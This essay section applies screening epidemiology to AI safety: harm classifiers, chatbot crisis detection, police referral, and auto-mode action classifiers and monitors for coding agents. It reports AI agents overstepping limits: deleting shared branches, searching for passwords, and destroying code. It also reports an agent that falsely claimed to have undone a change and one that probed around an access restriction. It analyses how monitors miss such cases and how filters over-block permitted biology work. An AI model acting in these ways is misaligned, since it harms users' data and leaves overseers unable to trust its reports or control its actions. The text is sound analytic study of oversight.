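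The choice between strategies also depends on cost per case. Suppose screening costs £1 a case and treating a flagged case costs £100. In the running example, the high-risk strategy then costs £6 million, so a population measure that prevents as many harms is cheaper if it costs less than £6 a case. Changing a product or a rule at its source can cost far less, but it requires a source that someone can change. In Western countries, most salt comes from processed and restaurant food, so a government can deal with manufacturers. In rural China, most of it comes from home cooking, so researchers there tried a salt substitute that people could use at home.

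When nobody can act on the cause, finding the people most at risk may be the only option. Rose accepted this but called the high-risk strategy palliative, because every generation has new high-risk people to find. High risk is also an imperfect guide to who will benefit. *The High-benefit Approach* points out that some high-risk people don't respond to treatment and get only its side effects.

Most researchers in this debate recommend both strategies. If a population measure cuts everyone's risk by 17% and a treatment then halves the remaining risk of the flagged cases, together they prevent about 315 harms. That is slightly less than twice the 172 that each would prevent alone, because the population measure has already prevented some of the harms that the treatment would have stopped.

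The population measure can also shrink the treatment programme. Suppose a risk score follows a bell curve and doctors treat the top 5% of people. Lowering everyone's score by a quarter of a standard deviation would leave 2.9% above the old threshold, so doctors would have about 40% fewer people to treat.

In practice the two strategies still compete for money. Chiolero and co-authors worry that ever lower treatment thresholds will use up funds that could have gone to population measures. Manuel and colleagues reported that statins took about 1% of Canada's health spending, while the entire public health sector, which also deals with every other disease, received about 2%.

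## Flagging harmful AI outputs and conversations

Chatbot developers use both of Rose's strategies. They screen for dangerous conversations, and they train their models to give everyone better replies.

### How developers screen a chatbot

A classifier can check a user's message before the model answers, the answer while the model is writing it, or both. Staff can also review everything an account has done over days or weeks.

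Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It generated the training examples from a written "constitution" of rules about what the model may help with. The first version checked messages and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

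The successor has two stages. The first is a probe, which multiplies the model's activations by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Since the model has already computed them, the probe adds almost no computation. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about one twenty-thousandth as many calculations as a small separate classifier.

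The probe produces a new score with every token (a word or part of a word), so a long answer offers many chances for a false alarm, as the million daily records did in Axelsson's network. To keep one odd word from triggering the probe, the researchers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens and use a running average when it runs.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe flagged. The probe and the classifier also disagreed more often than two separate classifiers did, so they probably share fewer errors.

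Some misuse is visible only across many requests. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic explained that it keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find such attacks and partly to identify false positives.

### False positives and captures

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points with the first version in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. This increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the 0.38 figure with the new version's 0.05% and calls the change an 87% drop.

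The new design probably deserves less credit than that. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a system of the older type, it refused 0.073% of real queries, so the drop to 0.05% is only about a third. The 2025 figure is also a share of conversations, while the 2026 figure is a share of queries.

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The figure is therefore a flag rate, and some of the refusals may have been correct.

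The capture rates come from test attacks, not real traffic. In the 2025 test, 86% of attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Testers made 198,000 attempts against the successor over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. That result shows how hard it is to find a weakness in the system, but not what share of harmful queries it catches. To measure that share, Anthropic would need to check a random sample of the queries that the system let through.

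We can still estimate the PPV for an assumed base rate. The table uses the shortcut formula with a 95% capture rate for both versions and treats the 0.38% as a flag rate.

| Assumed share of harmful queries | PPV at a flag rate of 0.38% | PPV at a flag rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.19% |

If one query in 100,000 is harmful, a million queries include ten harmful ones. The newer system would refuse about 500 queries, including nine or ten of the harmful ones, so it would refuse about 52 harmless queries for each harmful one it caught. Refusing a harmless chemistry question is a nuisance, but almost anyone would accept 52 such refusals to avoid helping someone build a weapon.

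The 0.05% rate also limits how much the system can catch. If 0.1% of queries were harmful, the system would miss at least half of them.

A high capture rate on a test set can also include many requests the model would have refused anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that monitors caught a smaller share of the harmful requests a model answers than of those it refuses. Suppose a model would refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful requests on its own, and a classifier flags 95% of those but only 50% of the other 100. The classifier's capture rate is 90.5%, yet it misses half of the requests the model would answer. Anthropic's 95% figure is less open to this objection because it refers to attacks that worked on the unguarded model.

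### Choosing a false positive rate in advance

Developers can choose an acceptable false positive rate and then find a threshold that meets it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, test a simple method for doing this. It runs the classifier on a set of conversations already known to be harmless and counts the false alarms at each possible threshold. If k of n harmless conversations set off an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

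(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen false positive rate

The method picks the acceptable threshold that flags most readily. The extra 1 allows for chance in which conversations were chosen. For a false positive rate of 0.05%, the developer needs at least 1,999 harmless conversations, and with that minimum, none can trigger an alarm. With 100,000 conversations, up to 49 can.

The method keeps the average false positive rate below the chosen level only if later conversations resemble the ones in the set. It also can't make a weak classifier catch more. In one experiment, Schirmer and colleagues used a classifier trained for that kind of data, which caught nearly all the harmful outputs. In another, they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier from Meta, on conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful answers, and it caught fewer than 80%.

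### Filters that are broad on purpose

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters much broader than the weapons classifiers. These filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. In the company's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. That rate can't be compared directly with the figure of 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and the filters cover more kinds of harm.

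At launch, Fable 5's biology filter came close to screening for a risk feature. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. This let Anthropic release the model for other work while it refined the classifier.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced biology flags by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier catches as many harmful requests as the old one, its PPV is almost seven times as high. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally flags harmful requests and research that could serve good or bad purposes, but it gives no capture rate.

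The filters still have what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of very likely harmless requests that the system blocks anyway. Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin larger in Fable 5 than in its earlier models. A wider margin makes sense when a model can do more damage. The response is also fairly mild, since the system passes a flagged request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user, instead of refusing.

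Even so, false alarms can drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the new model, says its filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still easier to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Axios reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The filters also reached the maximum score on Anthropic's own test of harmful cyber requests, but a perfect score can't show where they would fail, so it is weak evidence of the share of harmful requests they catch in use.

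### Small shares of a very large user base

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that well under 1% of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The Decoder, a technology news site, converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
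|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row. The message share for suicide also uses a wider definition, which includes suicidal thoughts and indirect hints. These figures cover one week in 2025, so many more people show these signs over a year, unless the same people show them every week.

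The estimates count people who may be in trouble, whatever the cause. Many of them would have been unwell even without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them.

OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change such low figures. With 800 million users, wrongly counting 0.05% of the people who show no sign of suicidal planning would add about 400,000 to the 1.2 million. The company also explains that finding a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false positives, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

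Suppose a detector flags 90% of the users with signs of suicidal planning and 1% of everyone else. Each week it would correctly flag 1.08 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million, for a PPV of 12%. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each case, OpenAI would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Automatically showing all 9 million people a crisis hotline would be far easier, and a PPV of 12% is more than enough for that.

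### Harm in conversations that look ordinary

A conversation that shows none of these signs can still harm someone. A chatbot might give bad medical or financial advice, encourage someone to depend on it for decisions, or agree with a mistaken plan. AI researchers call the tendency to flatter and agree with users "sycophancy".

OpenAI's estimates don't measure how much harm occurs in such conversations. Under the share formula, a flagged group making up 0.15% of users would account for most of the harm only if their risk were more than 666 times that of everyone else. At 100 times the risk, they would account for 13% of the harm, and at 1,000 times, 60%.

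The relative risk for suicide could be very high because the flag refers to explicit signs of planning, but 666 would be unusually high. In Simon and colleagues' study of American mental health clinics, visits scoring in the top 5% had about 18 times the suicide risk of other visits. For harms unrelated to suicidal planning, such as bad tax advice, the relative risk is probably close to one, in which case the flagged users would account for only about 0.15% of the harm.

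A random sample of ordinary conversations would help measure some of these harms. For example, reviewers could check medical answers against clinical guidelines. Other judgements are harder. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Those were difficult conversations about mental health, so reviewers might agree more often on ordinary ones.

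Loss of independence may not be visible in any single conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot to write one awkward email has lost nothing by asking, but may have lost something important if they can no longer write one without help. To measure that loss, researchers would have to follow people over time, and preferably assign them at random to different versions of a chatbot, much as the Chinese salt trial assigned villages.

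Rose's point about causes that everyone shares also applies here. If a model flatters all its users equally, a screen can't use flattery to separate the harmed users from the rest. It would find only the people most vulnerable to flattery, and their vulnerability might look like the cause.

### Reporting a user to the police

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that 27 others were injured. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

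In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said an automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and staff then reviewed whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI said it banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". According to The Decoder, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police before management decided against it.

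OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports the force's confirmation of this. The company later found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that OpenAI did not detect this account until the police had named the suspect.

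The screen found the account in June 2025, so the dispute is about the response. A ban may stop someone from using a chatbot to write malicious code, but it does little to stop a shooting, even if the person never opens another account. Referral can prevent violence that a ban can't, so the case for it is stronger here than for harms that happen inside the chatbot.

The difficulty is the number of other people a company would have to report. Suppose that in one year reviewers confirm violent content in 10,000 accounts, and 50 of the account holders will go on to attack someone. Only 100 accounts show credible and imminent planning, and 20 of those belong to future attackers. Suppose also that the police can prevent 30% of the attacks they hear about in advance. These numbers are invented to make the choice easier to examine.

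| Accounts to refer | Number | Future attackers | PPV | False referrals per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible and imminent planning | 100 | 20 | 20% | 13 |
| Other violent content | 9,900 | 30 | 0.3% | about 1,100 |

Referring the first 100 accounts makes sense for anyone who would accept 13 false referrals to prevent one attack. Referring the other 9,900 as well makes sense only for someone who would accept about 1,100. The average across all 10,000 is about 660, which could mislead a manager who would accept 800 into referring every account. To that manager, referring everyone would look better than referring nobody, but referring only the first 100 would be better still.

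The harm from a false referral depends on what the police do. A quiet conversation with a parent is much less harmful than an armed search of a home. A police force that receives 10,000 reports may also examine each of them less carefully. People with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot if they expect a police visit, which would make them harder to help. On the other hand, making 1,100 phone calls may seem worthwhile if it prevents a school shooting.

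*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, a news report, quotes OpenAI as saying that it has since changed its position and would refer this account to the police if it discovered it today. The shooting alone can't show whether that is the right policy. Like studying only heart-attack patients, looking back from an attack reveals a missed case but not how many similar people never hurt anyone. To judge a lower threshold, we would need to know how many more accounts OpenAI refers under it and what the police find.

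### Filtering compared with training the model

OpenAI also said in its 2025 announcement that it had trained ChatGPT's default model, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, to recognise distress, avoid confirming delusions and encourage people to seek help from others. This training can affect the model's replies in any conversation, whether or not a separate classifier has flagged it.

OpenAI measured the effect in three ways. It estimated how much less often the model's replies in real traffic fell short of the company's guidelines. It also tested the model on difficult conversations, using an automated grader for some and clinicians for others.

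| Area | Fewer poor replies in real traffic | Poor replies in automated tests, before and after | Fewer poor replies according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 65% | 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% to 3% | 42% |

The automated grader found reductions of 61% to 94% when comparing the new model with an earlier version of GPT-5, while the clinicians, who compared it with the older GPT-4o, found reductions of 39% to 52%. The clinicians' ratings are probably the best evidence that the replies improved, because the other two measures depend on OpenAI's own written definitions of a good reply. None of the three assessed whether users were better off afterwards.

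Training works much less well against people trying to defeat it. Anthropic reported that in the test of the first Constitutional Classifiers, Claude's own training stopped only 14% of the attacks. These were advanced attacks, so the 14% is a poor guide to how Claude responds to ordinary users. Developers add filters for weapons, where a single determined person can do enormous damage, because training so often fails against such attacks.

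Someone in distress is rarely trying to trick the chatbot, and there is often no clear line between a good reply and a harmful one. Training the model suits this problem better than flagging does, because the model can adjust its tone or ask a question instead of having to either answer or refuse. The model still has to recognise distress, but a mistake may only make its reply a little too gentle.

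A change that affects every conversation can also make things worse. Anthropic's September system card reports that the new model, tested without the extra filters, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions that Anthropic adds to every conversation on its own website improved the results. Such instructions are another population measure, and a company can change them much faster than it can retrain a model.

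Developers can both retrain a model and screen for high-risk conversations. OpenAI retrained its model and also began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which requires a classifier to find them. Suppose that 5% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, or 60,000 people, would get a poor reply. Training that cuts poor replies by 65% would help 39,000 of them. Moving conversations to a model that gives half as many poor replies would help 27,000 if the classifier found 90% of the conversations.

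Using both would leave 11,550 poor replies, provided the classifier works equally well on the conversations the newly trained model still handles badly. If those conversations are harder to recognise and the classifier finds only half of them, 15,750 would remain.

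## Screening the actions of AI agents

A bad answer from a chatbot usually does harm through the person who reads it, but an agent can do harm directly. For example, a single wrong command may delete a database before anyone has reviewed the command. Developers therefore screen what agents do as well as what they write.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on such a screen. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each command or change. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company worried that many users had stopped reading them. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks actions.

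Most of the incidents Anthropic had in mind involved an agent trying too hard to help. Two users, for example, made harmless requests. One asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a piece of software), and it began deleting branches on the shared server. The other user's agent failed to log in to a service and began searching the computer for other passwords it could use.

### How auto mode sorts actions

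Auto mode first sorts actions by type. Tools that only read or search files run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because programmers normally keep earlier versions of those files and can review the changes. The classifier checks the remaining actions, which include shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode therefore uses the type of action as a risk feature to decide which actions to test.

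The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that decides whether to block an action without reasoning about it, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter would block the action, the second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision.

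Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work, on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and on 1,000 invented attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

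The reasoning check can only release actions that the filter has stopped, so it was bound to reduce false alarms and add misses.

### What 52 examples can show

Nine misses out of 52 make 17%. If the 52 actions were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. For the fast filter alone the range is about 2% to 17%. (Its 6.6% is not a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

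Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample wasn't random either. It left out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which is a form of verification bias. If those actions are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the real miss rate is higher than 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed software change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

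### How often a block is right

Anthropic's post gives no base rate for dangerous actions, so we can't calculate the share of blocks that are correct (the PPV) from the post alone. If we assume a base rate, we can calculate the PPV with the odds formula.

| Assumed share of dangerous actions | PPV after the fast filter | PPV after the reasoning check | False blocks per correct one, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
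| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 2.0% | 48 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 480 |

The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects these figures. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the final PPV is 19% with a miss rate of 9% and 15% with a miss rate of 30%. The uncertainty has a much larger effect on the number of dangerous actions that get through, which would range from 90 to 300 per million actions screened.

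The base rate is probably not much higher than the table assumes. If Anthropic treated all 10,000 calls as harmless, its 0.4% is really a flag rate. Even if every one of those blocks had been correct, dangerous actions would be at most 0.4% / 0.83 of all calls, or about 1 in 200. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include the kinds that skip the classifier. If half of the calls skipped it, the classifier would have blocked 0.8% of those it checked.

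If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, the reasoning check removes about 81,000 false blocks per million actions but lets through about 104 additional dangerous actions, or one for every 780 false blocks removed. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a false block causes.

### Why a retry makes false blocks tolerable

Even a false positive rate of 0.4% per action adds up, because an agent can take hundreds of actions in a session. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false block in a harmless session of 200 screened actions would be 1 − 0.996^200, or 55%. A screen that ended the session whenever it blocked an action would therefore prevent agents from finishing many long tasks.

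Auto mode instead gives the agent the reason for the block and tells it to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user. A false block therefore usually leads to one retry. If a retry takes half a minute, false blocks add about two and a half minutes of retries for each dangerous action stopped when the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and 24 minutes when it is 1 in 10,000. Losing almost any database would be worse than that delay. If each false block instead wasted an hour of work, the delay would be about five hours at the first base rate and two days at the second.

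Retrying 780 actions at half a minute each would take only six and a half hours, which is a reason to use the fast filter alone. But the filter would wrongly block about 17 of the 200 actions in the example, so every harmless session would come close to the limit of 20 and the user would soon be answering prompts again.

False blocks probably also cluster within sessions, because an agent that needs an unusual tool for a task will keep using it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Gusto, a payroll company, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. If errors were independent, harmless sessions would reach that rate with only 26 screened actions each. Gusto's sessions may be short, but clustering would also lower the share of sessions with a block.

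Letting an agent retry after a block adds risk when the block was correct. Suppose an agent keeps attempting the same dangerous action in different ways, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each attempt. The chance that one gets through before the third block in a row is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The true figure should be lower, because a classifier that detects the danger once will often detect it again, and because Claude has instructions not to work around a block.

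### Harm in the actions that nobody checks

Some types of action skip the classifier, and these can be dangerous too. Suppose that 20% of an agent's actions go to the classifier and that these are ten times as risky as the rest. By the share formula, this 20% contains 71% of the dangerous actions. A classifier that catches 83% of the dangerous actions sent to it would then stop only 59% of all dangerous actions.

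*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks that were deliberately vague about how far the agent was allowed to go. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 37% of these were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checked. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Its worst result was on tasks that involved cleaning up files, where it missed 93%. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

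The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 30% of those that went too far and 32% of those that didn't, so a block was no evidence that an action had gone too far. That is much worse than Anthropic's own result, but Ji and colleagues built their tasks around the question that is hardest for the classifier, which is what the user has agreed to. Their figures describe the vaguest requests rather than ordinary work, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

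Edits inside a project can do real damage. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. In one, a programmer told Claude to add new code without changing any existing code. Claude changed a configuration file anyway, which kept the system from starting, and then falsely claimed to have undone the change. In another, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code that had taken 23 days to produce.

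Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity, and 134 involved destroying data or code without permission. These shares probably overstate how severe failures usually are, because people seldom report trivial ones. Nobody can calculate a failure rate per action from the reports, because the number of actions that went well is unknown. No screen for actions could catch the 86 failures in which the agent claimed without evidence to have done something, because such a claim isn't a tool call.

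### Why people miss rare things

Asking a person to approve each action may not be safer than relying on a classifier, because people get worse at finding things when there is seldom anything to find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for a target in a series of images. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did.

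Researchers have since found the effect in many other tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists baggage X-rays, mammograms, pictures of skin lesions and road hazards. Experience doesn't protect people from it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added cases. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers.

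Evans and colleagues admit that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment, and no patient depended on them. They missed fewer cancers in that session, even though one would expect those conditions to make them less careful.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they could still tell targets from everything else about as well as before. In the model of two overlapping curves, their threshold moves while the curves stay in place. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that some weak results went unpublished, so the average probably overstates the effect.

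When missing a rare harm would have very serious consequences, a higher threshold is the wrong response. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Programmers may get similar feedback each time they approve a command and nothing bad happens.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce it, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also produced more false alarms.

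### The study of 1,053 testers

Reading a command is different from searching a picture, so evidence from radiology can't establish how well programmers review agents. In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of human reviewers and the classifier. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands.

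The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
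| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 6 of the 116 it missed (5%). If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the capture rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline could be due to the low-prevalence effect, fatigue or both. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, some of the decline may reflect differences between the testers who reached the later requests and those who didn't.

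Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and knew less about what an agent should be doing there. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's main weakness is judging what a user has agreed to. Anthropic gives no false alarm rates for this study, although a tester who refused every request would have caught every dangerous command.

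Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these objections to explain fully. A careful engineer working on her own database could do several times better than the testers and still miss more than the classifier did. The study is weaker evidence about cases where only the user knows what she meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for important changes to live systems.

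The company also points out that users of Claude Code now approve 97% of requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Many actions also get no review at all, which is more telling. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to let some shell commands through without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval requests turned off. In those cases, the alternative to a classifier was no screening.

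### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each one for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Across all sessions, manual approval would look safer if auto mode sessions were more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the flag rates. Users also chose their own mode, and people with sensitive systems, where mistakes do more damage, may prefer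 to approve actions themselves.

Outside companies ran two further tests, both with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found that the classifier's miss rate on its attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in websites and other material could take over an agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with every check turned off. If those were the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so this test provides very little evidence of what the classifier adds.

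Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

### How common are dangerous actions?

The PPV of any of these screens depends on a base rate that nobody has published. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies built on its models. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Around 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, though Anthropic treats that as an upper limit.

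Claude made these judgements from the text around each call, without access to the rest of the customer's system. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Because the sample counts calls rather than tasks, tasks that take hundreds of calls weigh heavily in it.

Most irreversible actions are harmless, so 0.8% is the frequency of a risk feature (irreversibility), not the base rate of harm. By the share formula, irreversible actions would account for most harms only if they were more than 124 times as risky as other actions. That ratio is large, but it might hold for lasting harms, since people can repair many of the harms that other actions cause.

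Flagging irreversible actions for human review would also be practical. An agent taking 200 actions would need about 1.6 approvals on average instead of 200, and a person who sees two requests a day may actually read them. Adding a classifier would help more. Among actions that both stages of auto mode would block, perhaps one in six is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before screening. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would do much better at reviewing the blocked actions, if they knew why they were seeing them.

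IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an AI model reviews nearly all the work of the company's own coding agents within 30 minutes of a session ending and passes suspicious cases to staff. In the five months to March 2026, the model reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did in a session. About 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. No alert from real use reached the highest level, which is meant for signs of deliberate scheming.

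With 20 million trajectories, 1,000 alerts would be one in 20,000. This flag rate differs from the base rate because it includes tests and any false alarms but leaves out cases the monitor missed. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate in real use. The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised a top-level case.

OpenAI did find that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported on their own, along with others. That is encouraging, but employees probably report the incidents that are easiest to notice. Evans and colleagues suggest a better check for radiologists, which is to audit them routinely by planting known cases in their normal workload. Developers could do the same with records of known misbehaviour. This doesn't require many cases, unlike random sampling of ordinary ones, but the resulting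 capture rate applies only to harms like those planted.

A review after a session ends comes too late to stop anything in it, but it can improve later sessions. In one flagged session, an agent tried several ways around an access restriction before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI traced this partly to the wording of the agent's standing instructions and changed them, which made similar incidents less frequent and lowered the risk across all sessions.

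### Sandboxes and undo

Some protections apply to every action, whether or not it looks dangerous. A sandbox, for example, confines everything an agent does to a closed environment, separate from the rest of the computer or network, so it doesn't have to distinguish good commands from bad ones.

Sandboxes can get in the way of useful work, which often needs access to something outside them. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but troublesome, because someone has to configure it for each new ability, and giving an agent network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox blocks harmless downloads as readily as leaks, and users who tire of these false positives may turn it off.

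Anthropic has since added "hard denies" to auto mode, which block actions such as sending secrets to an outside service even if the user seems to have agreed. The classifier still has to recognise these actions, but it no longer has to judge whether the user consented to them. Errors in judging consent caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

Being able to undo an agent's actions limits the harm from the bad ones that still happen. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares ways of approving an agent's commands in a test system that reverses any command the approver blocks. One of these methods, YoloFS, blocks nothing. After every command, it gives the agent a summary of what changed and tools to inspect and reverse the changes.

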